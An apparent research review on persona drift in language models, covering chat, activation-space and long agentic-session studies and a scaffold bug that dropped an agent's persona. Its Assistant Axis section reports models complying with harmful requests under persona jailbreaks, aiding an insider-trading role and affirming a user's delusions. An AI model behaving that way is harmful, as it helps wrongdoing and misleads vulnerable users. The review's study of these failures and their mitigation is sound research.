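A character in a long relationship also has to keep up with what has happened in it. ANCHOR, an audit of AI companions by Venkit and colleagues, examined this in 2,008 conversations, with 27 personas, nine interaction schedules and three ways of storing memories. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on real long-term conversations, reports that the companions in ANCHOR averaged 44.4% on "trajectory accuracy", which concerns the shared history, and did little better than guessing when they had to pick the user's current state from four options. None of the memory systems fixed either problem.

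Poor recall is distinct from persona drift but can look like it. A companion could forget a user's new job and still be recognisably the same character. But an emulated researcher's judgment depends on the history of her project. If she forgets that an instrument gave a false reading last week, she may trust it today, and this will look like a lapse in character even if her standards haven't changed. Refreshing her persona description wouldn't help, since it never mentioned the false reading.

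### From Gaston to an obscure scientist

Characters faded fastest in the task-oriented dialogues, which are the chats most like research. Even these resemble research poorly. Giving a recipe requires no judgment that would distinguish Gaston from anyone else, and the user supplied a new question every round, whereas an autonomous agent spends most of its time reading the results of its own actions. The coding sessions of Ding and colleagues are closer to how an autonomous agent works.

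Luz de Araujo and colleagues chose fictional characters because they are well documented and give a clear standard for judging fidelity. That makes them useful for showing that drift happens and which way it goes, but it also makes them unlike the materials scientist. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about Gaston, so his name alone may evoke much of his character. The data may include almost nothing about her, in which case her persona depends on the text the laboratory supplies and could fade faster than his.

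The scientist's persona could also fade less visibly, since a careful, polite scientist already sounds rather like the default assistant. Gaston's rate of loss therefore can't be used to estimate hers, as it could be too high or too low. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens found in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* that even in short tests, how consistently a model plays a persona depends on the persona, on stereotypes and on the model's design.

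Fame also affects the judging. *The Miranda Hypothesis* (Thomas, 2026), a talk on evaluating historical personas, uses the example of a simulated Abraham Lincoln who gives a persuasive answer about presidential war powers. Thomas distinguishes a recognisable Lincoln from a historically accurate one and proposes working with a historian to test for the difference. For an obscure scientist, a judge has no popular image to compare the simulation with, only one of scientists in general. If the simulation drifts into a generic careful scientist, as is likely, the judge might still give it high marks, though her colleagues could tell the difference.

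Even for famous characters, it can be unclear what should count as drift. All eight descriptions in *Persistent Personas?* tell a story in which the character changes. Lestat, for example, grows from a selfish hedonist into someone more compassionate. If he is kinder in round 100 than in round 1, that may register as drift on the personality test, even though it fits his description. *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating traits that should stay fixed from psychological states that should respond to what has happened. A laboratory simulating a real researcher would at least have to specify which year's version of her it wants.

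Some habits may be easier to preserve than others. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) compared how personas behaved in the same game with different stories. Personas stayed more consistent when their descriptions translated into particular actions. For a Llama model, "prefers learning through conversation" led to more talking in every story, while a persona defined by big-picture, conceptual thinking had no behaviour that stayed distinctive across the stories. Over 30 pairings of model and persona, the number of such distinctive behaviours accounted for 65% of the variation in how consistent a persona stayed.

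That study changed the story but not the length of the run, so it provides no direct evidence about drift. It does suggest writing the materials scientist's persona as things she does. Unlike "thinks rigorously", "confirms every result on a second instrument" is an action that a model can carry out in any project and that the laboratory can look for in the logs at step 3,000.

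## Tracking a persona inside the model's activations

The measurements so far all relied on what the model wrote, but a model could keep using the materials scientist's phrases after it has stopped enacting much else about her. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead look for the persona in its activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while producing each new token.

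A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for flattering replies tend to lie on one side of those for frank replies, the direction from the frank group to the flattering group tracks flattery.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into an automatic procedure in *Persona Vectors*. A language model first writes pairs of system prompts, one to encourage a trait and one to discourage it. For "impolite", one prompt calls for harsh replies and the other for polite ones. The model under study answers questions under both prompts, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait.

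*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the method to altruism in a small Qwen model. At a given layer, the persona vector is

v = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ),

where Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the average activations over the altruistic and the non-altruistic answer in pair *i*. S is the set of pairs in which the first answer scored at least 50 and the second scored less. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common and leaves what the trait changed.

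A projection measures how far a reply's average activation lies along such a direction. Suppose activations had only two entries and the direction, scaled to length 1, was (0.6, 0.8). A reply with an average activation of (5, 10) would have a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If a later reply averaged (10, 5), its projection would be 10, so the model would have moved one unit back along the direction. A third reply averaging (13, 4) would also have a projection of 11, even though it is ten units from the first, because a projection ignores movement at right angles to the direction.

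### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues extended the method from traits to whole characters. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, including editor, jester and oracle, and to write five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, such as how they viewed people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge removed the answers that didn't play the role and separated those that fully played it from those that still identified as an AI. The researchers then averaged the activations at each model's middle layer over a role's remaining answers to get its role vector.

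The researchers then ran principal component analysis on the role vectors. This finds the direction, or component, along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama were enough to account for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators and reviewers. The default assistant was almost at the end of this component, but well inside the range of the roles on the next nine.

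The Assistant Axis is a simpler contrast that points in a similar direction:

v = a − (1/R) Σⱼ rⱼ,

where a is the default assistant's average activation and the rⱼ are the vectors of the R fully played roles. Lu and colleagues recommend this over the first component, which may not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, it didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest.

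Researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding multiples of it to a model's activations as it ran, a technique called steering. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

### Researchers start near the assistant

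For this test, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the assistant end, including debugger and researcher, because models usually play them while still identifying as an AI. When told to be a researcher and asked who it was, Llama described a researcher's work and then added that it had no personal experiences, emotions or opinions. But Llama took on human identities more readily than the other two models, and as a planner it called itself Ethan Thompson.

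For an emulated researcher, this is the most important result in the study. If the model never moved far from the default assistant, it had little of her persona to lose. Her projection on the axis could stay flat for 3,000 steps whether the model was faithful to her or was the default assistant throughout, and the axis couldn't distinguish the two. However, the prompts described generic occupations, and a model given a named scientist and her papers might start further from the assistant. The test also asked about identity, and a model that calls itself an AI could still choose the experiments she would.

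*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of smaller models, suggests that the assistant persists even when a model adopts a more colourful persona. The researchers examined Gemma 3 4B with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. The model answered emotional messages as itself or as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each of the four characters. Characters in stories the model wrote lacked most such assistant features.

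Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate writing as a character, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode, from writing as an assistant who describes one. One feature of this mode was active in 45% of Jane's samples and in at least 97.5% of samples for each of the other three characters. Jane was also the character most like the assistant by their measure of shared features. A careful, helpful scientist would probably be closer to Jane than to the dog, so the model might play the scientist with the same partial immersion. The emotional messages may have exaggerated the overlap, since almost any speaker would likely respond to them with comfort.

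### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues next tracked models through conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject, they wrote five user profiles and had a model generate 20 topics per profile, making 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user, to make sure the results didn't depend on which model played the user. The model under study had no system prompt, so they were measuring drift from the default assistant, not from an assigned persona.

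Coding conversations kept all three models near the assistant end. Writing conversations mostly did too, though Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for particular creative voices. Therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved the models well away from it. For Llama, discussions of AI had the stronger effect.

A further analysis suggests that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest user message, rather than on small pushes that build up over the conversation. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings and used them to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Anthropic's summary of the research, however, describes the models as drifting "steadily" in these conversations.

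Slow accumulation should produce roughly the opposite result. Let p(*t*) be the model's position after message m(*t*). If each message pushed the model on from wherever it was, then

p(*t*) = p(*t* − 1) + f(m(*t*)),

and the latest message would predict the change well. It would predict the position less well, since that would also depend on every earlier push. The results fit better with

p(*t*) = f(m(*t*)) + noise,

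where the position depends mainly on what the user has just said. Consecutive messages in a conversation tend to be similar, so f changes little between turns and much of the measured change is noise. That would explain the low figure of 10%.

This doesn't rule out accumulation, because each user message itself depends on the conversation before it, as Lu and colleagues point out. A simulated user might push harder as the model's replies became stranger, and the regression would attribute to the latest message an effect that had built up over many turns. The analysis also pooled all four subjects, so some of its success may come from distinguishing therapy messages from coding messages. Models may differ too. When Danilov and colleagues held longer emotional conversations with two small models, Gemma entered the immersive state at once, while Llama drifted into it over several turns.

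If the latest input matters most, a simulated scientist could be displaced quickly rather than over thousands of steps. Much of an autonomous agent's input is tool output, which resembles the technical requests that kept models near the assistant end. She would also be easier to recover, since the right message could bring her back. But when Leins and colleagues simulated students with ADHD, restating the full persona just before a reply restored it only slightly, so recent text can't be the only influence.

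In one conversation, Qwen drifted out of an assigned persona in this way. Lu and colleagues told it to be an information broker who arranges insider trading, and its projection moved away from the assistant end. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough explanations, Qwen was back in the assistant's normal range. When then asked to help obtain a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

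The researchers don't count this as persona drift, because they use the term for movement away from the assistant. But if the goal had been to simulate the broker, the simulation would have failed. This is only one example, though it fits Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that fictional characters faded faster when given tasks than when interviewed.

Fifteen turns of coding is also much shorter than an autonomous run. Ding and colleagues did find drift from the assistant's register in much longer coding sessions, though inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored it.

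### Testing the cause by capping activations

Models that had moved away from the assistant also behaved worse. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one message and made a harmful request in the next. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. That alone doesn't show that the movement caused the compliance, because some roles are also more villainous than others.

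They tested the cause with activation capping, which prevents the projection from falling below a threshold τ. With v scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

In the two-dimensional example, with τ = 11, the reply at (10, 5) has a projection of 10, one unit below the threshold. Capping adds one unit of v and moves the reply to (10.6, 5.8), where the projection is 11. Activations already above the threshold don't change.

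Capping activations in several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. These jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training by assigning it a harmful character. The researchers also replayed the user's messages from conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it responded to the same messages with appropriate caution, so the difference must have come from the intervention.

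This is good evidence that movement along the axis contributes to the behaviour. But capping is not a way to preserve a simulated individual, because it holds the model near the default assistant, where the individual is already likely to end up.

### Distance from the assistant is not closeness to a person

The axis measures how far a model is from the default assistant, and very different characters can be equally far away. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" had similar projections, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A rash scientist and a sceptical one could likewise have identical projections. If the materials scientist stopped insisting on a second instrument but stayed equally far from the assistant, her projection would not change.

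In ordinary chat replies, the components of persona space together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Of the three models, only Qwen had reasoning training, and the researchers turned off its thinking mode, so the study doesn't show how a persona changes within a chain of thought. All three were open-weight models, so it also doesn't show whether a frontier model has a similar axis.

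Later work has reproduced the axis but not the drift experiment. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A vector built with the method of Chen and colleagues reached 0.831.

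The axis did not transfer well to other languages. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each of 30 other languages, and the similarity of these axes to the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. In all 30 languages, the default assistant fell below the threshold used for capping in English. An agent that switched languages during a run could therefore appear to drift when its persona hadn't changed, so a monitor would need a separate baseline for each language.

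Other studies suggest limits on what a single direction can capture. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that different kinds of harmful training moved a model in largely different directions, with only a partly shared component. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding by Bhandari and colleagues that the directions for the Big Five personality traits were not independent. A change in one trait's projection may therefore partly reflect a change in another trait.

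The same paper cites Frising and Balcells, who found that personality directions worked well for detecting traits but less well for steering them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that researchers have found the one direction the model uses to represent a persona.

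### A direction for one person

To track the materials scientist, a laboratory would need a direction in the model's activations that is specific to her. Research on personalised writing offers a starting point. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) builds steering vectors from user profiles, and *FleetPilot* (2026) computes a direction from a user's history and can change it with each query. Both methods are designed to produce text that suits a particular user, not to monitor a simulated person over a long run.

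The choice of comparison would matter a great deal. Subtracting the default assistant's activations from the scientist's would mostly give a direction for scientists in general. A better contrast would be

v = (average activation as her) − (average activation as other careful materials scientists),

with both averages taken over the same decisions. A fall in this projection could then show her turning into a generic colleague.

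But the direction could track the wrong thing. *FleetPilot* notes that its meaning depends on what differs between the paired inputs. If the laboratory built it by comparing her papers with her colleagues' papers, it might mostly capture her favourite alloys or her prose style. To capture her judgment, the laboratory would need pairs that differ only in the decision, such as whether to accept a result from one instrument. She, or people who know her work well, would also need to confirm which choice she would make. The laboratory would then still have to show that a falling projection onto the direction predicts worse decisions late in a run.

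## Long coding sessions with thousands of tool calls

Ding and colleagues measured drift in coding work far longer than Lu and colleagues' 15-turn chats. Twenty-nine people gave them 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, some thousands of steps long. After reading these sessions, models still described themselves as AI, but many stopped talking like the default assistant. This seems to be the opposite of what happened to Gaston and Lestat, who came to talk more like the default assistant.

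### The questions and the control

*ContextEcho* has 25 probe questions about the model's identity, experiences, tastes, relationship with the user and life as a programmer, such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" A judge model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounds like the default assistant. An answer that disclaims any personal preference scores 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 about halfway through a session when it said its favourite language was Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

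The drift gap for a model M at step *t* is

Δ(*t*, M) = J(filler) − J(session),

where J(session) is the model's average score after the real session up to step *t*, and J(filler) is its average score after equally long filler. A positive gap means that the session removed some of the assistant's disclaimers.

For the main comparison, Ding and colleagues cut the 9,643-step session at 12 points between step 100 and step 8,800. They gave each shortened session to 23 models from ten organisations and asked the five questions about programming. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83, or more than a quarter of the scale.

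| Model | After filler | After the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

### What changed, and how soon

In 17 of the 23 models, the gap was at least 0.30, always towards fewer disclaimers. Knowing who developed a model or whether it had reasoning training did not help predict the size of the gap.

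A gap near zero can mean that a model kept its disclaimers, as Llama 3.3 70B did, or that it had few to begin with, like Opus 4.1, which stated preferences freely even after filler. The session still affected Opus 4.1. When Ding and colleagues asked it for a bare one-line command, its typical answer was seven to ten times as long after a real session as after filler.

Newer models vary just as much. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20, the largest in the study, while Claude Fable 5.1 had +0.16 and GPT-6 had +0.01.

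The drift was mostly in the persona's manner of speaking. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", but only 0.09 on questions like "What is your name?". Of the 22 models tested, 21 showed no drift on factual questions, such as what 7 times 8 is.

The change also came early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +0.68 after a single step, Haiku 4.5 reached +0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 reached +0.68 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and was about 0.04 smaller in the last third than in the first. Sessions from unrelated work shift the register about as much, so the history of a particular project can't be the cause.

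If an emulated researcher's manner shifts in the same way, a laboratory could detect it within her first fifty steps. Her judgment might change differently from her manner. Geng and colleagues found a similar difference between models' stated beliefs and their actions.

Compaction barely changed the gap. Over 169 compaction events, the average change was −0.03, within the ±0.08 that Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as negligible. This makes sense if the kind of text matters most, because a summary of coding work is still about coding. But in the 9,643-step session, they took the later measurement 100 steps after each compaction. Some models need only 5 to 25 steps to drift, so the measurement could have missed a brief reset. The result also applies only to register, and a summary that leaves register unchanged may still drop facts or instructions the agent needs.

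### A small average and divided judges

The results from the full set of sessions are much weaker than those from the one long session. The main model in the full set was Claude Sonnet 5, and its average gap was only +0.165. When Ding and colleagues had five judge models score the answers, the average ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 depending on the judge, so even whether Sonnet 5 had moved away from the assistant's register or towards it depended on which judge scored it. The consensus of all five was +0.037.

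Part of the reason is that Sonnet 5 drifts little. In a sample of ten sessions, Haiku 4.5 had a gap of +0.62 and GPT-5.5 had +0.49, and every family of judges ranked both gaps above those of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The open-weight model Qwen3 32B averaged +0.469 and had a positive gap in all 57 sessions. Judges also agree better when the gap is large. On 250 answers from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 scored the gap at +0.90 and GPT-5 at +0.82. It is reasonable to conclude that some models drift a good deal, and that nobody can yet say whether Sonnet 5 does.

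Small samples misled the researchers more than once. With five answers per condition, DeepSeek V3 appeared to have a gap of −1.00 at one point in the session, but the gap was +0.44 with 125 answers per condition.

A more basic problem is that each of the 23 models read a transcript that Claude had produced and answered as if the transcript were its own. A shift in GPT-4.1 may therefore be imitation of Claude's manner, and how GPT-4.1 would change over a session of its own remains untested. Claude Code transcripts caused about twice as much drift as Codex transcripts in the same model, which fits with imitation, though the two sets of sessions also differed in other ways.

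The standard test gave the models a window of only about 30,000 characters, so "step 8,800" means where in the session the text came from, not how much of the session the model had read. Ding and colleagues repeated part of the test with the full text and got a similar pattern.

The probes' opening instruction to set the coding task aside doesn't cause the drift. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 still had a gap of 1.18 late in the session, about the same as with it.

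The study's main limitation for emulated researchers is that no model had an assigned persona. It measured how far the default assistant keeps its disclaimers, which a simulated scientist shouldn't have in the first place. Losing them also didn't clearly make the agents worse at their jobs. Ding and colleagues compared a model's next tool call with the recorded one at 25 points in the long session. Models did better after reading the real session than after reading an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 0.324 when the recent text concerned the same task and 0.024 when it didn't, so the benefit came from knowing the task. The problems appeared in chat without tools, where the Claude models often broke formatting instructions.

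### Why characters and disclaimers both fade

A long context may outweigh the model's initial specification, which would reconcile these results with the chat studies. Requests for recipes and travel plans look like a chat with an assistant, so Gaston starts to sound like an assistant. A coding session looks like two colleagues at work, and colleagues have favourite programming languages. In both cases the model moves towards the speaker that the surrounding text suggests, as the persona selection model would predict.

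Ding and colleagues' results with reminders fit this idea. Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.00 when the reminder was in a recent user message and 2.57 when it was in the system prompt, so recent text seems to have more influence. Even an irrelevant exchange about unit conversions raised Sonnet 5's score from 1.54 to 2.00. The full reminder raised it to 2.91, but that gain is less impressive because the reminder includes "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which nearly dictates the answers.

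However, the gap doesn't widen as the context grows, and it should if the context were gradually outweighing the specification. The kind of text appears to matter more than the amount. Likewise, the fictional characters faded faster during tasks than during interviews of equal length.

The amended explanation is still incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues ran their story replays without the persona description, the model at first picked up the character from the world and the earlier scenes, but drifted from it as the transcript grew. If context were so powerful, those scenes, which were full of the character's own behaviour, should have been enough to sustain the persona. An explicit description can also survive agentic work. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that an agent called Paul never lost its persona in the 46 tests that kept the description in the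 system prompt.

At least three influences seem to shape the persona: its description, the kind of text around it, and the default that training put into the weights. During tasks, the surrounding text and the trained default both weaken the Gaston persona, whereas in an interview the text supports it. In a coding session with no assigned persona, the text changes how the default assistant talks without replacing it. That would explain why the answers about identity hardly changed, and why pushing Qwen3 32B back along the Assistant Axis didn't restore the disclaimers.

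This account is plausible, but three influences of unknown strength can be made to fit almost any result. Nobody appears to have run a proper test, which would put the same persona through a long coding session and through filler, then repeat both without a persona.

On this account, agentic work should make the materials scientist more willing to state opinions, as real scientists do. A judge who scored her manner might therefore find her more lifelike at step 3,000 than at step 1, even if by then she was choosing experiments as any coding agent would.

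### Assigned personas during tool use

Training for agentic work gives models habits such as planning briefly, calling the next tool and finishing the task. These habits could override an assigned persona while the model is working, even if the persona returns when someone asks the model a question.

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. It puts a full profile of an invented person, with hundreds of attributes, in the system prompt and gives the model a task whose outcome should depend on one attribute that the task never mentions. For example, a vegan has to order dinner from a menu that doesn't label the vegan dishes. The model might do this in a questionnaire, in a chat with someone who repeatedly suggests salmon, on a website or in a desktop application. In most cases a program checks the model's actions, such as what it put in the cart.

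Among the best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of the 2,460 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%. Tool use evidently doesn't erase a persona in the system prompt.

Using a desktop application seems to weaken the persona in some models. Six OpenAI models attempted the same 140 scenarios in all four settings, and every one did better in the questionnaire than in the desktop application. The difference was 5 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, which could be chance, and 24.3 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. But the application requires a model to read the screen and click in the right place, so some failures may be misplaced clicks.

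Passing a scenario in one setting didn't guarantee passing it in another. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80% and 89% of the scenarios in each setting, but only 64.3% in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 37.9% in all four. These figures look worse than they are, because passing in all four settings is harder than passing in any one. If Astra's results in the four settings had been independent, it would have passed only 52% of the scenarios in all four (0.850 × 0.857 × 0.893 × 0.800).

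Some models operated the device correctly but made choices that didn't fit the persona. One persona distrusted social media and had to choose apps for a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 completed every step of the set-up, then installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps. GPT-6 Sol chose an encrypted notebook and a weather app that requested few permissions. An emulated researcher could fail as Astra did, by running an analysis correctly and then accepting a result that the real scientist would have rejected.

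Huang and colleagues also describe "capability intrusion", in which a model fails to suppress an ability that the persona lacks. Their example is a young pupil who starts solving formal algebra. A simulated scientist might use a statistical method that the real one doesn't know or has always avoided. The answer might be better, but it would no longer show what the real scientist would have concluded.

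Values and attitudes to risk held up well in all four settings, but tastes in food, media and sport often did not, especially when the other party in a chat pushed against them. This is mildly encouraging, since a scientist's insistence on a second instrument is more like an attitude to risk than a taste in food. However, only 34 tasks involved risk, and none involved scientific judgment.

The benchmark also doesn't show how much of this success comes from the persona, since a model's default choice often suits the character anyway, as it did in *ANIMASK*. *MatrAIx* (2026), a system for simulating large populations, addresses this by also testing personas with the opposite trait. If one programmer likes heavily commented code and another dislikes it, a model that always comments its code heavily can satisfy only one of them. A laboratory could do the same with a cautious scientist and a hasty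 one.

None of this measures drift, because Huang and colleagues scored the outcome of each errand without varying how much work came before it. A model that orders the right dinner on its first errand might not do so on its five-hundredth.

### What training for agentic work might do

No published study appears to have measured how well a model plays a persona before and after agentic reinforcement learning, which trains a model on multi-step tasks with tools by reinforcing successful runs. The nearest evidence comes from training on mathematics.

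In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its score for persona consistency on a role-play test fell slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06. Training it to imitate written solutions instead lowered the score to 2.53. When the researchers added a random persona to each problem and still rewarded only correct answers, the score rose to 3.41.

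They explain the loss with a simplified model in which training never rewards a style directly, but favours styles that tend to produce correct answers. The new probability of a style *s* is proportional to

π(*s*) × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ(*s*)],

where π(*s*) is its old probability, μ(*s*) is how often it leads to a correct answer, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a model instructed to be the materials scientist works cautiously half the time and hurriedly half the time. Cautious work earns the reward on 20% of tasks, because it often runs out of steps, and hurried work earns it on 80%. If e^(1/β) is 10, the two styles get weights of 2.8 and 8.2, and the cautious share falls from 50% to about 25%. The opposite would happen if the reward depended on being right and caution helped. The effect on her judgment would therefore depend on what the training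 tasks rewarded, and "agentic training" alone doesn't settle that.

Training can also make a model worse at following instructions to take another view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, then told them to answer from the other side. As training went on, the models increasingly chose the trained side, whichever side the prompt asked for. This was mostly because they had stopped recognising which answer belonged to the other side, and retraining them to recognise it restored much of the lost ability.

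Some of Dierking and colleagues' partly trained models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it. If agentic training had the same effect on a simulated scientist's caution, the model could write a good paragraph on why results need confirming and then not confirm them. This is speculative, because the researchers deliberately trained on one-sided answers and used no tools.

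Some evidence also suggests that agentic skill and role-play interfere with each other in training. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes how training a model for role-play damaged its ability to use tools. A later training stage restored that ability to its original level and kept the role-play strong.

Agentic training and coding sessions may make a model wordier rather than terser. In an example from *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model that had learned by imitating short, action-heavy records of agents at work rambled for 37,924 characters on an unrelated physics problem and guessed wrong. A model trained by another method solved the problem in 10,669. The Claude models in *ContextEcho* also became wordier after coding sessions. A laboratory that checked its simulated scientist only for clipped, businesslike prose could miss the effect of agentic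 training.

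## The agent "Paul": a persona kept in the history but no longer enacted

Gaston and Lestat faded even though their descriptions stayed in the context. A persona can also disappear because the scaffold stops sending its description to the model. This happened in February 2026 to "Paul", an always-on personal agent that talked to its user through Discord. Paul ran Claude Opus 4.5 on a customised version of OpenClaw, an agent scaffold.

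Between conversations, Paul received "heartbeats", scheduled messages that prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar product in which heartbeats reach the model as ordinary user messages and arrive only when it is idle. After a series of heartbeats, Paul's user sent a greeting. The agent answered as if Paul were somebody else and claimed it couldn't message the user on Discord, where the two were already talking. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent went back to talking as Paul.

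David Fraile Navarro investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, using a backup of the session, the persona files and the scaffold's source code.

### The missing prompt

Fraile Navarro first tested whether the persona had been gradually displaced by a long run of automated exchanges, which gave Paul little to do except acknowledge a check-in. Fraile Navarro rebuilt these exchanges with the same version of Opus 4.5, the original heartbeat prompt and the original tool outputs, and let the model write its own replies. One test replayed the recovered conversation word for word. The persona stayed in the system prompt in all these tests, and none of the 46 probes produced a failure.

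So repetition alone was not enough to cause the incident, although it could still occasionally break the persona. If heartbeats broke the persona 1% of the time, there would be a 63% chance of seeing no failures in 46 independent tests, but an agent with hourly heartbeats would fail about every four days.

The source code showed the actual cause. The scaffold ran Claude through Claude Code and added Paul's persona to Claude Code's system prompt in the command that started a session, but not in the commands that resumed one. Claude Code didn't save the added text, so every turn after the first ran without the persona, the heartbeat instructions or the information about Discord.

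Fraile Navarro confirmed this by recording what the software sent to the model in a two-turn session. The system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The missing 17,176 characters were the added sections, but the 21-message conversation history was intact.

The problem went beyond Paul's set-up. A version of OpenClaw's *CLI Backends* from about that time lists default settings for Claude that send the system prompt only on the first turn, and a resume command that omits it. Three months after the incident, someone independently reported that resumed sessions were behaving as generic Claude. OpenClaw's developers then made the scaffold send the persona on every turn by default.

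### One heartbeat was enough

The bug removed the persona from the system prompt but left everything Paul had said in the history, which made a useful experiment possible. Fraile Navarro ran 40 sessions with the bug and 20 control sessions in which the scaffold sent the persona on every turn. Each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the greeting from the original incident.

The replies could fail in three ways. An agent might give the user the standard acknowledgement meant for heartbeats, fail to recognise that it was on Discord, or treat Paul as someone else, which Fraile Navarro calls identity dissociation. A model judge that wasn't told which sessions had the bug scored the last two, and its scores agreed closely with a human coder's. At least one of these failures occurred in 37 of the 40 sessions with the bug and in none of the 20 control sessions.

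| Heartbeats before the greeting | Gave the heartbeat acknowledgement | Didn't recognise Discord | Treated Paul as someone else | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 15 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and further heartbeats didn't make failure more likely. This doesn't look like the gradual loss that attention decay would predict. The number of heartbeats did affect how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, half of them answered the greeting with only the acknowledgement. After 15, none did, and more explained that the message was for Paul.

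Losing the persona prompt didn't always cause a visible failure. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a conversation between Paul and a human that showed much of Paul's character. None of the 20 agents then dissociated on the first turn without the prompt. The conversation differed from the heartbeats both in involving a human and in what it said about Paul, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The content seems more likely to matter, because Robinette and colleagues found that models copy their own earlier replies, and an agent that has only acknowledged heartbeats has little of Paul to copy.

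Restoring the persona prompt made the agents speak as Paul again in every test. When the scaffold sent the prompt again with the greeting, 10 of 10 agents answered as Paul. Another 10 of 10 did the same when the restored prompt left out a note that the channel was Discord, so the agents weren't simply relying on that note. In each of five further sessions, the agent treated Paul as a third party on a turn without the prompt and spoke as Paul on the next turn, when the prompt was restored.

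Restating the full persona helped much less with the simulated students in Leins and colleagues' study, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. A model can call itself Paul as soon as it reads the name, but it has to convey a student's symptoms through how it describes a school day. Restoring the prompt might therefore bring back a character's name faster than the character's habits.

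### Represented and enacted identity

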